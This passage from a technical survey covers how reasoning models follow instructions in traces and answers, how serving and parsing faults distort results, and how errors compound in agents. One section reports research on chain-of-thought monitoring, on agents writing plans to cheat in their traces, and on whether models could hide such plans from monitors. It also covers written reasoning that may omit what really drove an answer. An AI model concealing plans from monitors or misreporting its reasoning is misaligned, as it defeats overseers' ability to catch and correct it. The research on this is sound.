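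The card doesn't describe the training examples or give a compliance rate. Compliance would be hard to define, since "low" doesn't specify a number of tokens. On questions about social bias, *BiasTrace* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b's traces averaged 24 tokens at low effort and 86 at medium, and at least half of the low-effort traces were empty. OpenAI reports that even the smaller gpt-oss-20b averages over 20,000 tokens on AIME problems. The effort level therefore changes the length of a trace, but much less than the task does.

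The same effort label can also mean different things on different models. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, reports that "medium" runs as "high" on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and that both "low" and "medium" run as "high" on GLM 5.3 Flash. A user who asks one of these models for medium effort and gets a long trace may think the model ignored the setting, when the model never received the level the user chose.

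Higher reasoning effort doesn't always improve scores, either. GPT-6 Astra's average score on Argo-Bench rose from 33.3 at low effort to 51.8 at extra-high, while Qwen 3.8 Max scored 26.3 at medium and 24.4 at high. An operator who uses the same effort setting on another model could pay for more reasoning and get worse results.

A prompt can also ask for a certain amount of reasoning without using these levels. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 budgets between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens and told it to finish thinking within 100 tokens of the budget, but the model thought for about 8,000 tokens regardless. Qwen3 can keep to a budget only because software stops the trace at the limit and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now.

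### Free-form instructions about the trace

The most direct comparison of adherence in traces and answers comes from Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*. They tested six open-weight reasoning models with between 14 and 671 billion parameters, including gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1. The benchmark has 300 items. Each pairs one instruction with a question, and the questions range from school maths to graduate-level science. There are six types of instruction:

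- reason only in a given language
- stay below a set number of words
- end with a fixed disclaimer
- use JSON
- write only in capitals
- use no commas

Each model received the items in two versions. In one, the instruction applied to the reasoning trace. In the other, the same instruction applied to a reasoning section that the model had to write inside its answer. The versions therefore differed mainly in where the model wrote its reasoning. Software checked all the results.

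On average, the models followed 57.3% of the instructions in their answers and 15.6% in their reasoning traces. The Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters had the highest rate in answers, 78.7%, but its rate in traces was only 25.0%. No model produced a trace in JSON or in capitals, although gpt-oss-120b followed the JSON instruction in 75% of its answers.

Even 15.6% probably overstates how far the instructions influence the traces. Of the 52 language items, 14 ask for English, so a model that always reasons in English would pass 27% of them. The lowest score on these items was only just above that. Kwon and colleagues also set the word limits so that about 20% of gpt-oss-120b's ordinary traces would pass. If that model ignored every instruction and reasoned in English, it would still satisfy about

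(14 + 0.2 × 53) / 300 ≈ 8%

of the items, where 53 is the number of items with word limits. The other models tend to write longer traces, so they would pass fewer of the limits by accident.

DeepSeek-R1 did reason in the requested language every time, though, so models have at least some control over their traces.

Adherence in traces was also lower on harder questions. For every model, it tended to rise with accuracy across the five question sources, with an average correlation of 0.78. Each correlation rests on only five points, so its exact size means little, but it stayed positive after Kwon and colleagues adjusted for trace length.

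### Why traces respond so little

Kwon and colleagues suggest that the cause is training. Developers improve reasoning by rewarding correct final answers and pay little attention to the format of the reasoning trace, so a trace in capitals earns the same reward as any other trace that leads to the right answer. By contrast, developers train models on many instructions about how to format answers.

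A fine-tuning experiment provides some support for this explanation. When Kwon and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on synthetic examples of traces that follow instructions, adherence in traces rose from 0.11 to 0.27 with the same architecture. Accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73, which could be chance with 300 questions. Training data evidently matter, but the fine-tuned model still didn't follow most of the instructions in its traces.

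In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported the same gap across 13 models, none of which followed more than 15.4% of the instructions about their reasoning traces. The conference paper on that work, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, adds that models follow these instructions less as they get more reinforcement learning, which also suggests that training is a cause. In October 2026, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that some models begin nearly all their traces with the same few phrases, such as "Okay", even when instructed to begin differently.

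### Why low adherence can be useful

Developers use reasoning traces to monitor their models. An agent that is about to cheat on a task may write its plan in the trace, where a person or another model can catch it. This works only if the model can't hide such a plan. A model that can't keep its trace in lower case when a user asks probably can't hide a plan there either, so OpenAI regards low adherence in traces as good news for safety.

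OpenAI also points out limits to this argument. Its tests use harmless requests as a stand-in for deliberate concealment, and a model may control some features of its trace better than others. Nobody fully understands why adherence is low or knows whether it will stay low as models improve. Traces could also become less informative for other reasons, such as developers training directly on their content. OpenAI said it would report adherence in traces for its future frontier models, so that a rise could serve as an early warning.

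Kwon and colleagues regard the same result as a defect. Users may want to read the reasoning in their own language, operators may want short traces to save money, and auditors may want steps in JSON that a program can check. They argue that models that follow such instructions are easier to supervise.

These positions concern different kinds of instruction, so they conflict less than they seem to. A trace in JSON can contain everything a prose trace would, but a trace that avoids a certain subject may hide something important. OpenAI's tests include both kinds, such as using only lower case and avoiding certain keywords. A developer could reasonably want a model to follow the first and not the second, but a single adherence score wouldn't show whether it does. Switches and effort levels partly avoid this problem because they let users choose how much a model reasons, but not what the trace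 leaves out.

### What a written reasoning section shows

The +++Reasoning line in the Rome prompt is an instruction about the answer, because the labelled "Reasoning" block it specifies is part of the response. It closely resembles the ReasonIF version with a reasoning section inside the answer, so a model is much more likely to follow the user's instructions for this block than for its reasoning trace.

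But the "Reasoning" block need not show how the model reached its answer. Suppose a reasoning model considers plague, civil war, taxation and invasion as causes in its trace and settles on civil war and invasion. That conclusion is already in its context when it starts the block, so it only has to write a convincing argument for it. It may leave out the rejected causes, or present a lucky guess as a careful deduction. If the product hides the trace, the user can't compare it with the block.

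When a model writes no trace, the block can be part of how it reaches its answer, because the model writes it before the "Final Answer" and each word can influence what follows. But the block, like a trace, may be incomplete, because much of the network's computation never appears as text. Van Deventer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models omitted information that had influenced their answers, even though they had no incentive to conceal it.

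The order of the output also matters. If the model combines both directives in the Rome prompt by putting an "answer" field before a "reasoning" field in the JSON, the written reasoning can't have influenced the answer.

### How reasoning affects adherence in answers

Several studies have tested whether models follow instructions less because a long reasoning trace separates the instructions from the answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with MathIF, a benchmark of 420 prompts. Each prompt has a maths problem and one to three constraints that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese, using no commas or ending with a fixed phrase. Of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B did best, satisfying every constraint on 50.7% of the prompts. Only five others exceeded 40%. Adding the constraints also reduced the share of problems solved for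 21 of the 23 models.

These scores don't show that reasoning caused the failures, so Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on maths problems and tested them before and after. The SFT used long traces from another model, and the reinforcement learning (RL) rewarded correct answers. These are the percentages of prompts on which each model satisfied every constraint:

| Starting model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL only |
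|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 |

Adherence fell in all twelve cases, but with 420 prompts, only the drops for Qwen2.5-7B are clearly larger than chance would produce. The other models' adherence was already low.

The training data also contained only maths, so the loss may come from what the data left out rather than from reasoning itself. The development of Qwen3-32B suggests developers can largely avoid this loss. Later training that included instructions raised the model's IFEval score in thinking mode by 12 points and lowered its AIME 2024 score by only 2.4 points.

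### Whether longer traces do more harm

Fu and colleagues found that adherence was lower in responses with longer traces. But adherence was also lower on harder problems, which tend to need longer traces, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

Two of their experiments changed the length directly. In one, they kept a small model reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it tried to stop. On school maths problems, the share of constraints satisfied fell steadily as they did this more often, from two times to eight. In the other, they trained the same model with reinforcement learning and varied the maximum length of its responses:

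| Maximum length in training | Prompts with every constraint satisfied (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1 | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3 | 39.8 |

The paper describes a consistent decline in adherence, though the score rises slightly between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The scores at the shortest and longest limits differ by nearly five points, only a little more than chance could explain.

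Fu and colleagues also tried repeating the constraints at the end of the trace, just before the answer. For Qwen3-32B, this raised the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of problems solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The improvement is consistent with a long trace diluting attention to the instructions, though it could also come from the emphasis that repetition adds. Repeating the constraints at the start of the prompt would separate these explanations, but the study didn't include that test.

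### Reasoning on request

Many models can reason without special training if the prompt tells them to think step by step first. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, studied 15 models, mostly by comparing direct answers with answers that followed such a request. They used IFEval and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 prompts in which some requirements depend on others. Reasoning lowered adherence for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for all of them on ComplexBench. They also compared two models with versions that developers had trained to reason. These are some of the results, as percentages of constraints satisfied:

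| Model | Source of the reasoning | IFEval: without | IFEval: with | ComplexBench: without | ComplexBench: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Prompt | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompt | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompt | 86.9 | 79.5 | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Prompt | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompt | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
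| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Training | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Training | 85.2 | 83.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |

The large losses all come from models that reasoned because the prompt told them to. Models trained to reason lost under two points, and DeepSeek-V3 and R1 also differ in other parts of their training. The paper's warning about reasoning therefore applies mainly to adding "think step by step" to a prompt for a model that wasn't trained to reason.

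Li and colleagues also read more than 1,500 test cases to see where reasoning mattered. It helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with exact wording, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content at length and then broke a simple word limit, or when it added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply that was supposed to be entirely in another language. For the Rome prompt, reasoning first could well improve the JSON.

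### The constraint-attention measure

To find out why reasoning hurts, Li and colleagues measured how much attention a model gives to the instructions while writing its answer. GPT-4o first marked the words in each prompt that state a constraint. For each token of the answer, the researchers then computed

constraint attention = (1/|C|) Σⱼ aⱼ,

where C is the set of marked tokens, the sum runs over those tokens, and aⱼ is the attention weight on token j, averaged over all heads and layers. Finally, they compared the average over the answer with and without reasoning.

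Reasoning lowered attention to the prompt's constraints in most cases. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the drop was larger on average when reasoning made the response worse, especially in the early and middle layers.

Some of this drop is dilution, which any added text causes whether or not it distracts the model. If attention were spread evenly, putting a 900-token trace after a 100-token prompt would cut the measure by 90%. The difference between good and bad outcomes is more informative, but it is still a correlation. Li and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship between reasoning length and adherence, which is hard to reconcile with simple dilution and with the MathIF results. This may be because reasoning about an everyday writing task is much shorter than reasoning about competition maths, so length has less chance to affect adherence.

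### Attempts to recover the loss

*When Thinking Fails* also tests four remedies for models that reason on request:

- *Worked examples* of good reasoning and answers in the prompt brought small gains for some models and large losses for others. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 77.3% to 44.5% on IFEval.
- *Self-reflection*, in which the model reviews its response and can revise it, helped 11 of 14 models on IFEval but hurt 10 of 14 on ComplexBench. It also needs a second run of the model.
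- *Self-selection*, in which the model first judges whether the task needs reasoning, helped 10 of 14 models on IFEval and all of them on ComplexBench. The models chose to reason too often.
- *A separate classifier*, trained for each model to predict when reasoning will help, gave the most consistent gains. For example, it raised Llama 3 8B from 59.0% to 69.7% on IFEval.

The paper measures these gains against always reasoning. Compared with never reasoning, the classifier often did worse. On IFEval, ten of the 13 models in the results table scored higher with direct answers than with the classifier, including Llama 3 8B, which scored 75.2% with direct answers. The researchers tested the classifier on only half of the data, so small differences may not mean much, but someone who mostly writes IFEval-style prompts for these models could leave out the request to reason. Self-reflection did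 beat direct answers for some models, including DeepSeek-V3, which rose from 85.2% to 88.3%.

### Whether newer models still show the loss

Most of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Results for Qwen3, released in spring 2025, look different. In the Qwen Team's own tests, all eight sizes scored 0.2 to 4.7 points higher on IFEval with thinking than without. But on LengthCtrl, which tests length instructions, the 32-billion-parameter model scored nearly 14 points lower with thinking.

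*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off, keeping the weights the same and removing the reasoning trace before scoring. Thinking helped with some types of constraint and hurt with others, so an overall score can hide these opposite effects.

The best evidence from a 2026 model comes from the ComplexIF test, where turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's pass rate by 15 points. Many constraints in that test involve counting or precise placement, and a reasoning trace lets the model draft a response and check it. The gain is about as large as the worst loss in *When Thinking Fails*.

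Reasoning doesn't help with every exact task, though. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, which resemble some constraints but aren't instructions about style or format. With one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking than with it, and thinking hurt it most clearly on recognising palindromes. Gemma 4 31B performed almost identically in both modes on four tasks it had nearly mastered.

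The loss reported in 2025 therefore no longer looks general, at least for open-weight models trained to reason. None of these tests compares adherence with reasoning on and off in a leading closed model from 2026. For now, a user who needs a story of about 500 words from Qwen3 may do better with "/no_think", while one who needs a keyword at an exact position in a Qwen3.5 response will probably do better with thinking on.

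## How parsing errors spread into outputs

A model can follow an instruction and still score as if it had ignored it. Software formats the prompt before the model reads it, and more software interprets the output afterwards, so a fault in either can look like poor adherence. Errors spread in four main ways:

- A malformed prompt changes the first tokens the model writes, and those tokens steer the rest of the response.
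- The model applies a directive to the wrong part of its response.
- A *parser*, the program that picks out the parts of an output that other software needs, rejects a correct response or cuts it short.
- A damaged response stays in the conversation, where the model reads it again before each later step.

These errors are easy to count in tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a function's name and arguments in a fixed format, and software parses that text and runs the function. The function won't run if the software can't parse the text.

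### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, known for reliable tool calls. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running one version of it, K2-0905, on vLLM, the serving program that had also caused trouble for Olmo Hybrid. These are the results on Moonshot's own test of 4,000 requests:

| | Tool calls made | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
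| Moonshot's official service | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 |
| vLLM, before any fix | 248 | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM, after all fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 |

The engineer found three faults in how K2's files and vLLM worked together, but anyone who saw only the middle row might have concluded that K2 was bad at using tools.

The first problem was in K2's template, which adds the markers that open the assistant's turn only if the software passes it a particular setting. As a security precaution, vLLM passes only settings that the template function names explicitly. K2's function accepted this one through a catch-all, so vLLM dropped it without an error message and the prompt ended right after the user's message. The model then continued the conversation in plain text instead of starting a reply. Most of these responses ended normally, so an agent's software would have treated them as finished answers.

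To find this fault, the engineer applied the template by hand and sent the result to a part of vLLM that doesn't add one. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights and engine hadn't changed, so the cause had to be the formatting. Moonshot fixed it by naming the setting explicitly.

The second fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. A message that consists only of a tool call has an empty string as its text. vLLM converted that string into a list with one empty item, but K2's template expected a string and printed the list as code:

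```
[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]
```

The model therefore saw an earlier assistant turn that began with this fragment. Moonshot changed the template to handle both strings and lists.

The third fault was in the parser. K2 normally labels each call with an ID such as "functions.search:2", but it sometimes wrote just "search:2". vLLM's parser found the function's name by splitting the ID at the full stop. When there was no full stop, the parser hit an error and discarded the call, even if the call was otherwise correct.

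The model often wrote short IDs because it was imitating those from another system in the conversation history. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming every ID in the history before the model reads it. The first two fixes also made short IDs less common, since a model is more likely to write well-formed calls after reading a well-formed history.

The vLLM post gives counts only from before the first fix and after the last, so it's unclear how many calls each fix rescued. The experiment with the hand-made prompt suggests that the missing markers did the most damage. (The post's text gives 971 valid and 316 invalid calls at the end, but its table has the 1,007 and 318 shown above, which match Moonshot's published results.)

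### What remained the model's own error

The fixes closed about three quarters of the gap in valid calls, but 24% of the calls on vLLM were still invalid. The engineer found that K2 sometimes called tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation. This error comes from the model itself, though the post doesn't report how many of the 318 invalid calls it explains.

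Moonshot's official service runs the same model but adds a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to block calls to tools that aren't listed in the request. The service's perfect score therefore measures the model and the Enforcer together. Without the Enforcer, the service would probably produce some invalid calls too.

### Moonshot's test of other providers

Moonshot runs the same 4,000 requests on other companies' services and publishes the results in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It uses two measures. *Trigger similarity* is an F1 score for whether a provider's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official service does:

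F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of requests on which both the provider and the official service call a tool, FP is the number on which only the provider does, and FN is the number on which only the official service does. *Schema accuracy* is the share of a provider's tool calls that have the required structure.

The official service's results vary between runs because the model's output is partly random. For K2-0905, official runs averaged 84% on trigger similarity, with a low of 82.7%. The repaired vLLM set-up scored 83.6%, so it called tools at the right times about as consistently as Moonshot's own service. Before the fixes, with only 248 calls, it couldn't have scored above about 33%.

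These are some of the results for K2-0905 from 15 November 2025:

| Provider or engine | Tool calls | Trigger similarity | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | reference | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 80% or more | 100% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 80% or more | 76.0% |
| Together | 1,266 | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Groq's calls were all well formed but often came on different requests from Moonshot's. Together's calls mostly came on the same requests as Moonshot's, but some were malformed. A test that checked only the format of the calls, or only which requests led to them, would have passed one of these providers.

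Of the 14 deployments outside Moonshot, seven had schema scores above 96% and six had scores between 71% and 76%. The higher-scoring group may use a component like the Enforcer that the lower-scoring group lacks. Moonshot advises every provider to add one, but its table doesn't show which providers have.

A provider that does well with one model may do worse with another. DeepInfra's schema accuracy was 100% for K2-0905 but 86.9% for K2 Thinking, Moonshot's reasoning model. K2 Thinking made tool calls on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests when served by the provider Chutes, compared with 1,958 on the official service.

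Moonshot competes with the providers its test ranks, and trigger similarity counts any disagreement with Moonshot's service as the provider's mistake. The test itself also caused some earlier failures. Its conversation histories contained short IDs that Moonshot's service had generated, and only that service renamed them before passing them to the model. Moonshot has since corrected the IDs.

Moonshot AI released a broader test in 2026. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of the odd benchmark scores users had reported to wrong sampling settings, such as temperature. The new test checks those settings first. It also includes competition maths problems with long answers, because some memory faults and quantisation losses don't show up in short ones. A full run takes about 15 hours on 16 GPUs, which is too much for most customers choosing a provider.

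### gpt-oss-120b on different hosts

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on services from several companies, with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports the median scores from 32 runs of the AIME 2025 maths problems:

| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
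| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | – |

CompactifAI sells compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure scored low because the model never received the instruction to think harder. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft confirmed that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting and used medium for every request. Azure's 80% matches the score OpenAI reports for medium effort.

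The choice of host also affects scores on instruction-following tests. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that Amazon's version scored 4.9% below the leading host on IFBench. That difference is much smaller than the 18-point gap between leading companies' models, but large enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

Differences between hosts remained a year later. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an index that compares each host's version of a model with a reference copy that Artificial Analysis runs from the official weights. On 500 function-calling tasks, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, against 37% for the reference. Artificial Analysis attributes this to differences in how hosts parse and format tool calls. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 limited output length so tightly that they cut responses off before the model finished reasoning.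 The strictest scored half the reference or less on a set of difficult questions. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, so large differences between hosts are not inevitable.

By autumn 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, the overall scores of 15 hosts ranged from 78% to 104% of the reference, and ten scored at least 97%. Amazon, which was near the bottom in August 2025, had the highest score, while Together, which had shared first place then, was second from the bottom. The two comparisons use different tests, but host rankings evidently go out of date quickly.

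Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer is using. They suggest also recording the provider, the date, the context limit and how the service handles requests. Their data cover price, speed and compatibility, not answer quality.

### How common such faults are

Many of these faults produce no error message. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls them *silent errors* and collects cases from the public issue pages of vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving program. In one case, vLLM applied sliding-window attention incorrectly in Google's Gemma 3. The model's score on a common-sense benchmark fell by nearly 30%, but its answers still looked plausible. It gave $100 as the total cost of a food order, while the same model on a reference program gave $29. Developers spent months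 on wrong diagnoses before they found the cause.

Gu and colleagues sorted 70 resolved issues by cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The serving program's own logic | 30.6% |
| The model's definition or settings, including some chat templates | 25.5% |
| Low-level code for the processor | 24.5% |
| Rounding of numbers | 19.4% |

The most common symptom of silent errors, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score with normal-looking text, which resembles a weaker model more than a broken parser. Malformed JSON and broken tool calls were among the rarer symptoms.

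*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in an older and larger collection of 929 bugs from five serving programs, reported up to December 2024. It identified 28 root causes. Only 41 cases, or 4%, involved input and output handling, including 12 of wrong tokenisation, 10 of wrongly parsed requests and 5 of wrongly formatted output. In one tokenisation case, the program split the word "china" incorrectly. Input and output handling accounted for about 9% of the causes of bugs that produced unexpected output.

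These figures are shares of reported bugs, not of failed requests. One bug in a template can affect every conversation, as it did with Kimi K2, while a bug in processor code may affect only one kind of hardware. The figures may also undercount silent errors, because people don't report errors they haven't noticed. Of the 929 bugs in the collection, 65% caused a crash, which is easy to notice.

### Misreading what a directive covers

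A model can apply a directive to the wrong text even when software delivers the directive intact. In the Rome prompt, for example, a model that explains in prose and then answers in JSON has applied "+++OutputFormat(format=json)" only to the answer, while a strict check requires the entire response to be JSON.

A constraint's *scope* is the part of the response it applies to. *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu et al., 2026) describes each constraint by its scope, its target and its permitted range. In "the last sentence of every paragraph must have at most 12 words", the scope is the last sentence of every paragraph, the target is the number of words, and the range is 12 or fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 92.8% of the individual constraints on IFEval, where most constraints apply to the whole response, but 63.7% on the ScopeIF test, which has 1,000 prompts with constraints like the one above.

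The two small Qwen3 models studied most closely did best when a constraint covered the whole response, worse when it covered one kind of segment, such as every paragraph, and worst when one scope was nested inside another. Misreading the scope is only one possible reason, because a model can parse a rule about every sentence correctly and still break it in many places.

A newer test, *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), gives the opposite result for strong models. Models write a document from an outline, and the prompt lists each section's constraints under its name. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on these tasks and 0.71 on tasks whose constraints apply to the whole document. The much weaker GPT-5 nano scored 0.59 and 0.71. Strong models can evidently keep many local constraints apart when the prompt names the section for each one. In the ScopeIF test, the model often has to work out the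 scope from the grammar of a sentence, which may explain much of the disagreement. The tests also differ in other ways. For example, judge models score many of the LIFT constraints, including those on what each section has to discuss.

Training affects how well a model handles scope. After reinforcement learning on 16,968 prompts with varied scopes, Qwen3-8B satisfied every constraint on 19.6% of the ScopeIF test prompts, up from 7.2%. Its strict per-prompt score on IFBench rose from 31.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues also gave partial credit for near misses, but most of the IFBench gain didn't depend on it, since the same training data with a simpler reward reached 51.0%.

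### When the scorer misreads the answer

Benchmarks also parse outputs, and their parsing errors can look like the model's mistakes. If a prompt asks for ten titles of eight words each, a program has to find the titles before it can count their words, and one model may number them while another puts them in bold. Wen and colleagues tested several ways of checking such constraints by comparing the results with human labels. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge model, fixed rules matched the human labels on 86.0% of constraints, the judge alone on 92.3%, and the judge combined with checking programs written for each response on 93.5%. Fixed rules gave the wrong verdict about one time in seven, so a model with an unusual layout could lose many points for adherence even if it followed every instruction.

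Tests of knowledge have the same weakness. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, told 36 models to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer. A simple program searched for that line and compared the answer with the correct one. They then compared its verdicts with those of a judge model, which had agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. These are three of the largest losses, in percentage points of accuracy:

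| Model and task | Total loss | Answer not found | Answer found but not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, maths | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, finding answers in a text | 30.8 | 0.0 | 30.8 |

The middle column mostly reflects failures to follow the required format. Llama 3 70B gave maths answers in the wrong format over 60% of the time, and the scoring program counted these as maths errors. (A limit of 2,048 tokens may also have cut some responses off before the last line.) The right-hand column reflects a fault in the scoring program, which rejected Gemma's wording of the final line even though Gemma had written it as instructed. The same total loss can therefore occur whether or not a model followed the format.

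The loss doesn't shrink steadily with model size either. Llama 3 8B lost only 5.4 points on maths, so in a comparison scored this way, the larger model's lead would look much smaller than it is.

Some benchmarks reduce parsing errors by trying several search patterns in turn. In *ABCD* (2026), the first pattern found an answer in over 95% of most models' outputs but in only 70% to 80% for two DeepSeek models. A benchmark that used only that pattern would have marked 20% to 30% of the DeepSeek models' outputs as failures.

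Faulty extraction can also make a model look worse in another language. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available scoring script that treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. A German answer of "1.000", meaning one thousand, would become 1. A researcher who translates a prompt into German and sees the score fall could easily blame the model's understanding of German instructions.

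The raw output often shows where the fault lies, and NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* uses it to sort failed tool calls. If the model's own call syntax appears in the reply as ordinary text, or the final answer ends up in the reasoning field, the parser is probably at fault. If the reply is well formed but doesn't do what the request asked, the model or the engine probably failed. Cases that fit neither description, such as the suspected fault in gpt-oss's channels, need individual inspection.

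### How errors build up over many steps

An agent may make dozens of tool calls in one task. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. For 50 steps at 99%,

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

so about four tasks in ten fail. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

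H = ln(s) / ln(p).

The success rate on a multi-step task falls to one half after about 69 steps if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and after about 693 steps if each succeeds 99.9% of the time. A small improvement in a parser can therefore help an agent a great deal while making little difference to someone who asks single questions.

Real errors break both assumptions. They often cluster in certain tasks, for instance those that use a tool whose name the parser can't handle. Suppose 90% of tasks never fail and the other 10% fail at a tenth of their steps. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but the share of 50-step tasks that succeed is

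0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90,

not 0.605.

Software can also retry a failed step. If it detects half of the failures and retries each once, with the same 99% chance of success, the share of completed tasks rises from 60% to about 78%. But a retry helps only if the result can change. When K2 copied a short ID from the conversation history, a retry would start from the same history and could easily produce the same ID. And if a response looks like a finished answer, as many of K2's did, nothing triggers a retry.

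Errors can also make later errors more likely, so accuracy over t steps can be lower than pᵗ, which assumes a constant accuracy p at each step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task simple enough that most models got the first step right almost every time. The model received a dictionary that gave each word a number. In each turn, it got one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Without a reasoning trace, Qwen3-32B did best among the models in this test, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would still have been 86% after 15 turns.

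To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They checked only whether the model added the right number to the previous total, so it lost no points for inheriting a wrong total. With a fully correct history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Conversation length can't explain the drop, because it was the same each time.

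Qwen3 models with thinking switched on resisted the effect, and their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue patterns in their context, or that the models may work out each turn afresh because the software removes old reasoning traces. Removing earlier turns also helped models with thinking switched off, while telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. The task has only one kind of step, so the effect may differ in size for real agents, although the researchers also found it on more realistic agent benchmarks.

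Work on ordinary conversations supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) used GPT-4o to review conversations that ended in a wrong answer, and GPT-4o attributed roughly 70% to 90% of the errors to the tested model's earlier responses. Reviewing a conversation afterwards can't prove what caused an error, but the experiment with planted errors makes GPT-4o's explanation more credible.

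*TurnFlow* (2026) took tasks that agents consistently failed in conversation and put all the user's facts and constraints into a single prompt. The agents could then solve a substantial share of the tasks, so they had been able to follow those instructions but lost track of them during the conversation. No single remedy worked best for all models. Summaries of the facts so far raised one model's score by 7.3%, while a check after each response raised another's by 4.7%.

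Telling a model where it went wrong may work better than asking it to look for mistakes. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves unaided but can often fix an error once told where it is. A tool-call parser usually has that information. If vLLM's parser had returned "the ID has no full stop" instead of discarding K2's call, the model could have corrected the ID and tried again.

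## Enforcing instructions with software outside the prompt

When a parser reports an error in a tool call, the model can correct the call. Other software acts earlier, by rewriting the prompt before it reaches the model or by intervening while the model generates its answer. How much reliability this adds depends on the instruction. Software can ensure that an answer is valid JSON but has no comparable way to ensure that it is formal.

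### Interpreters

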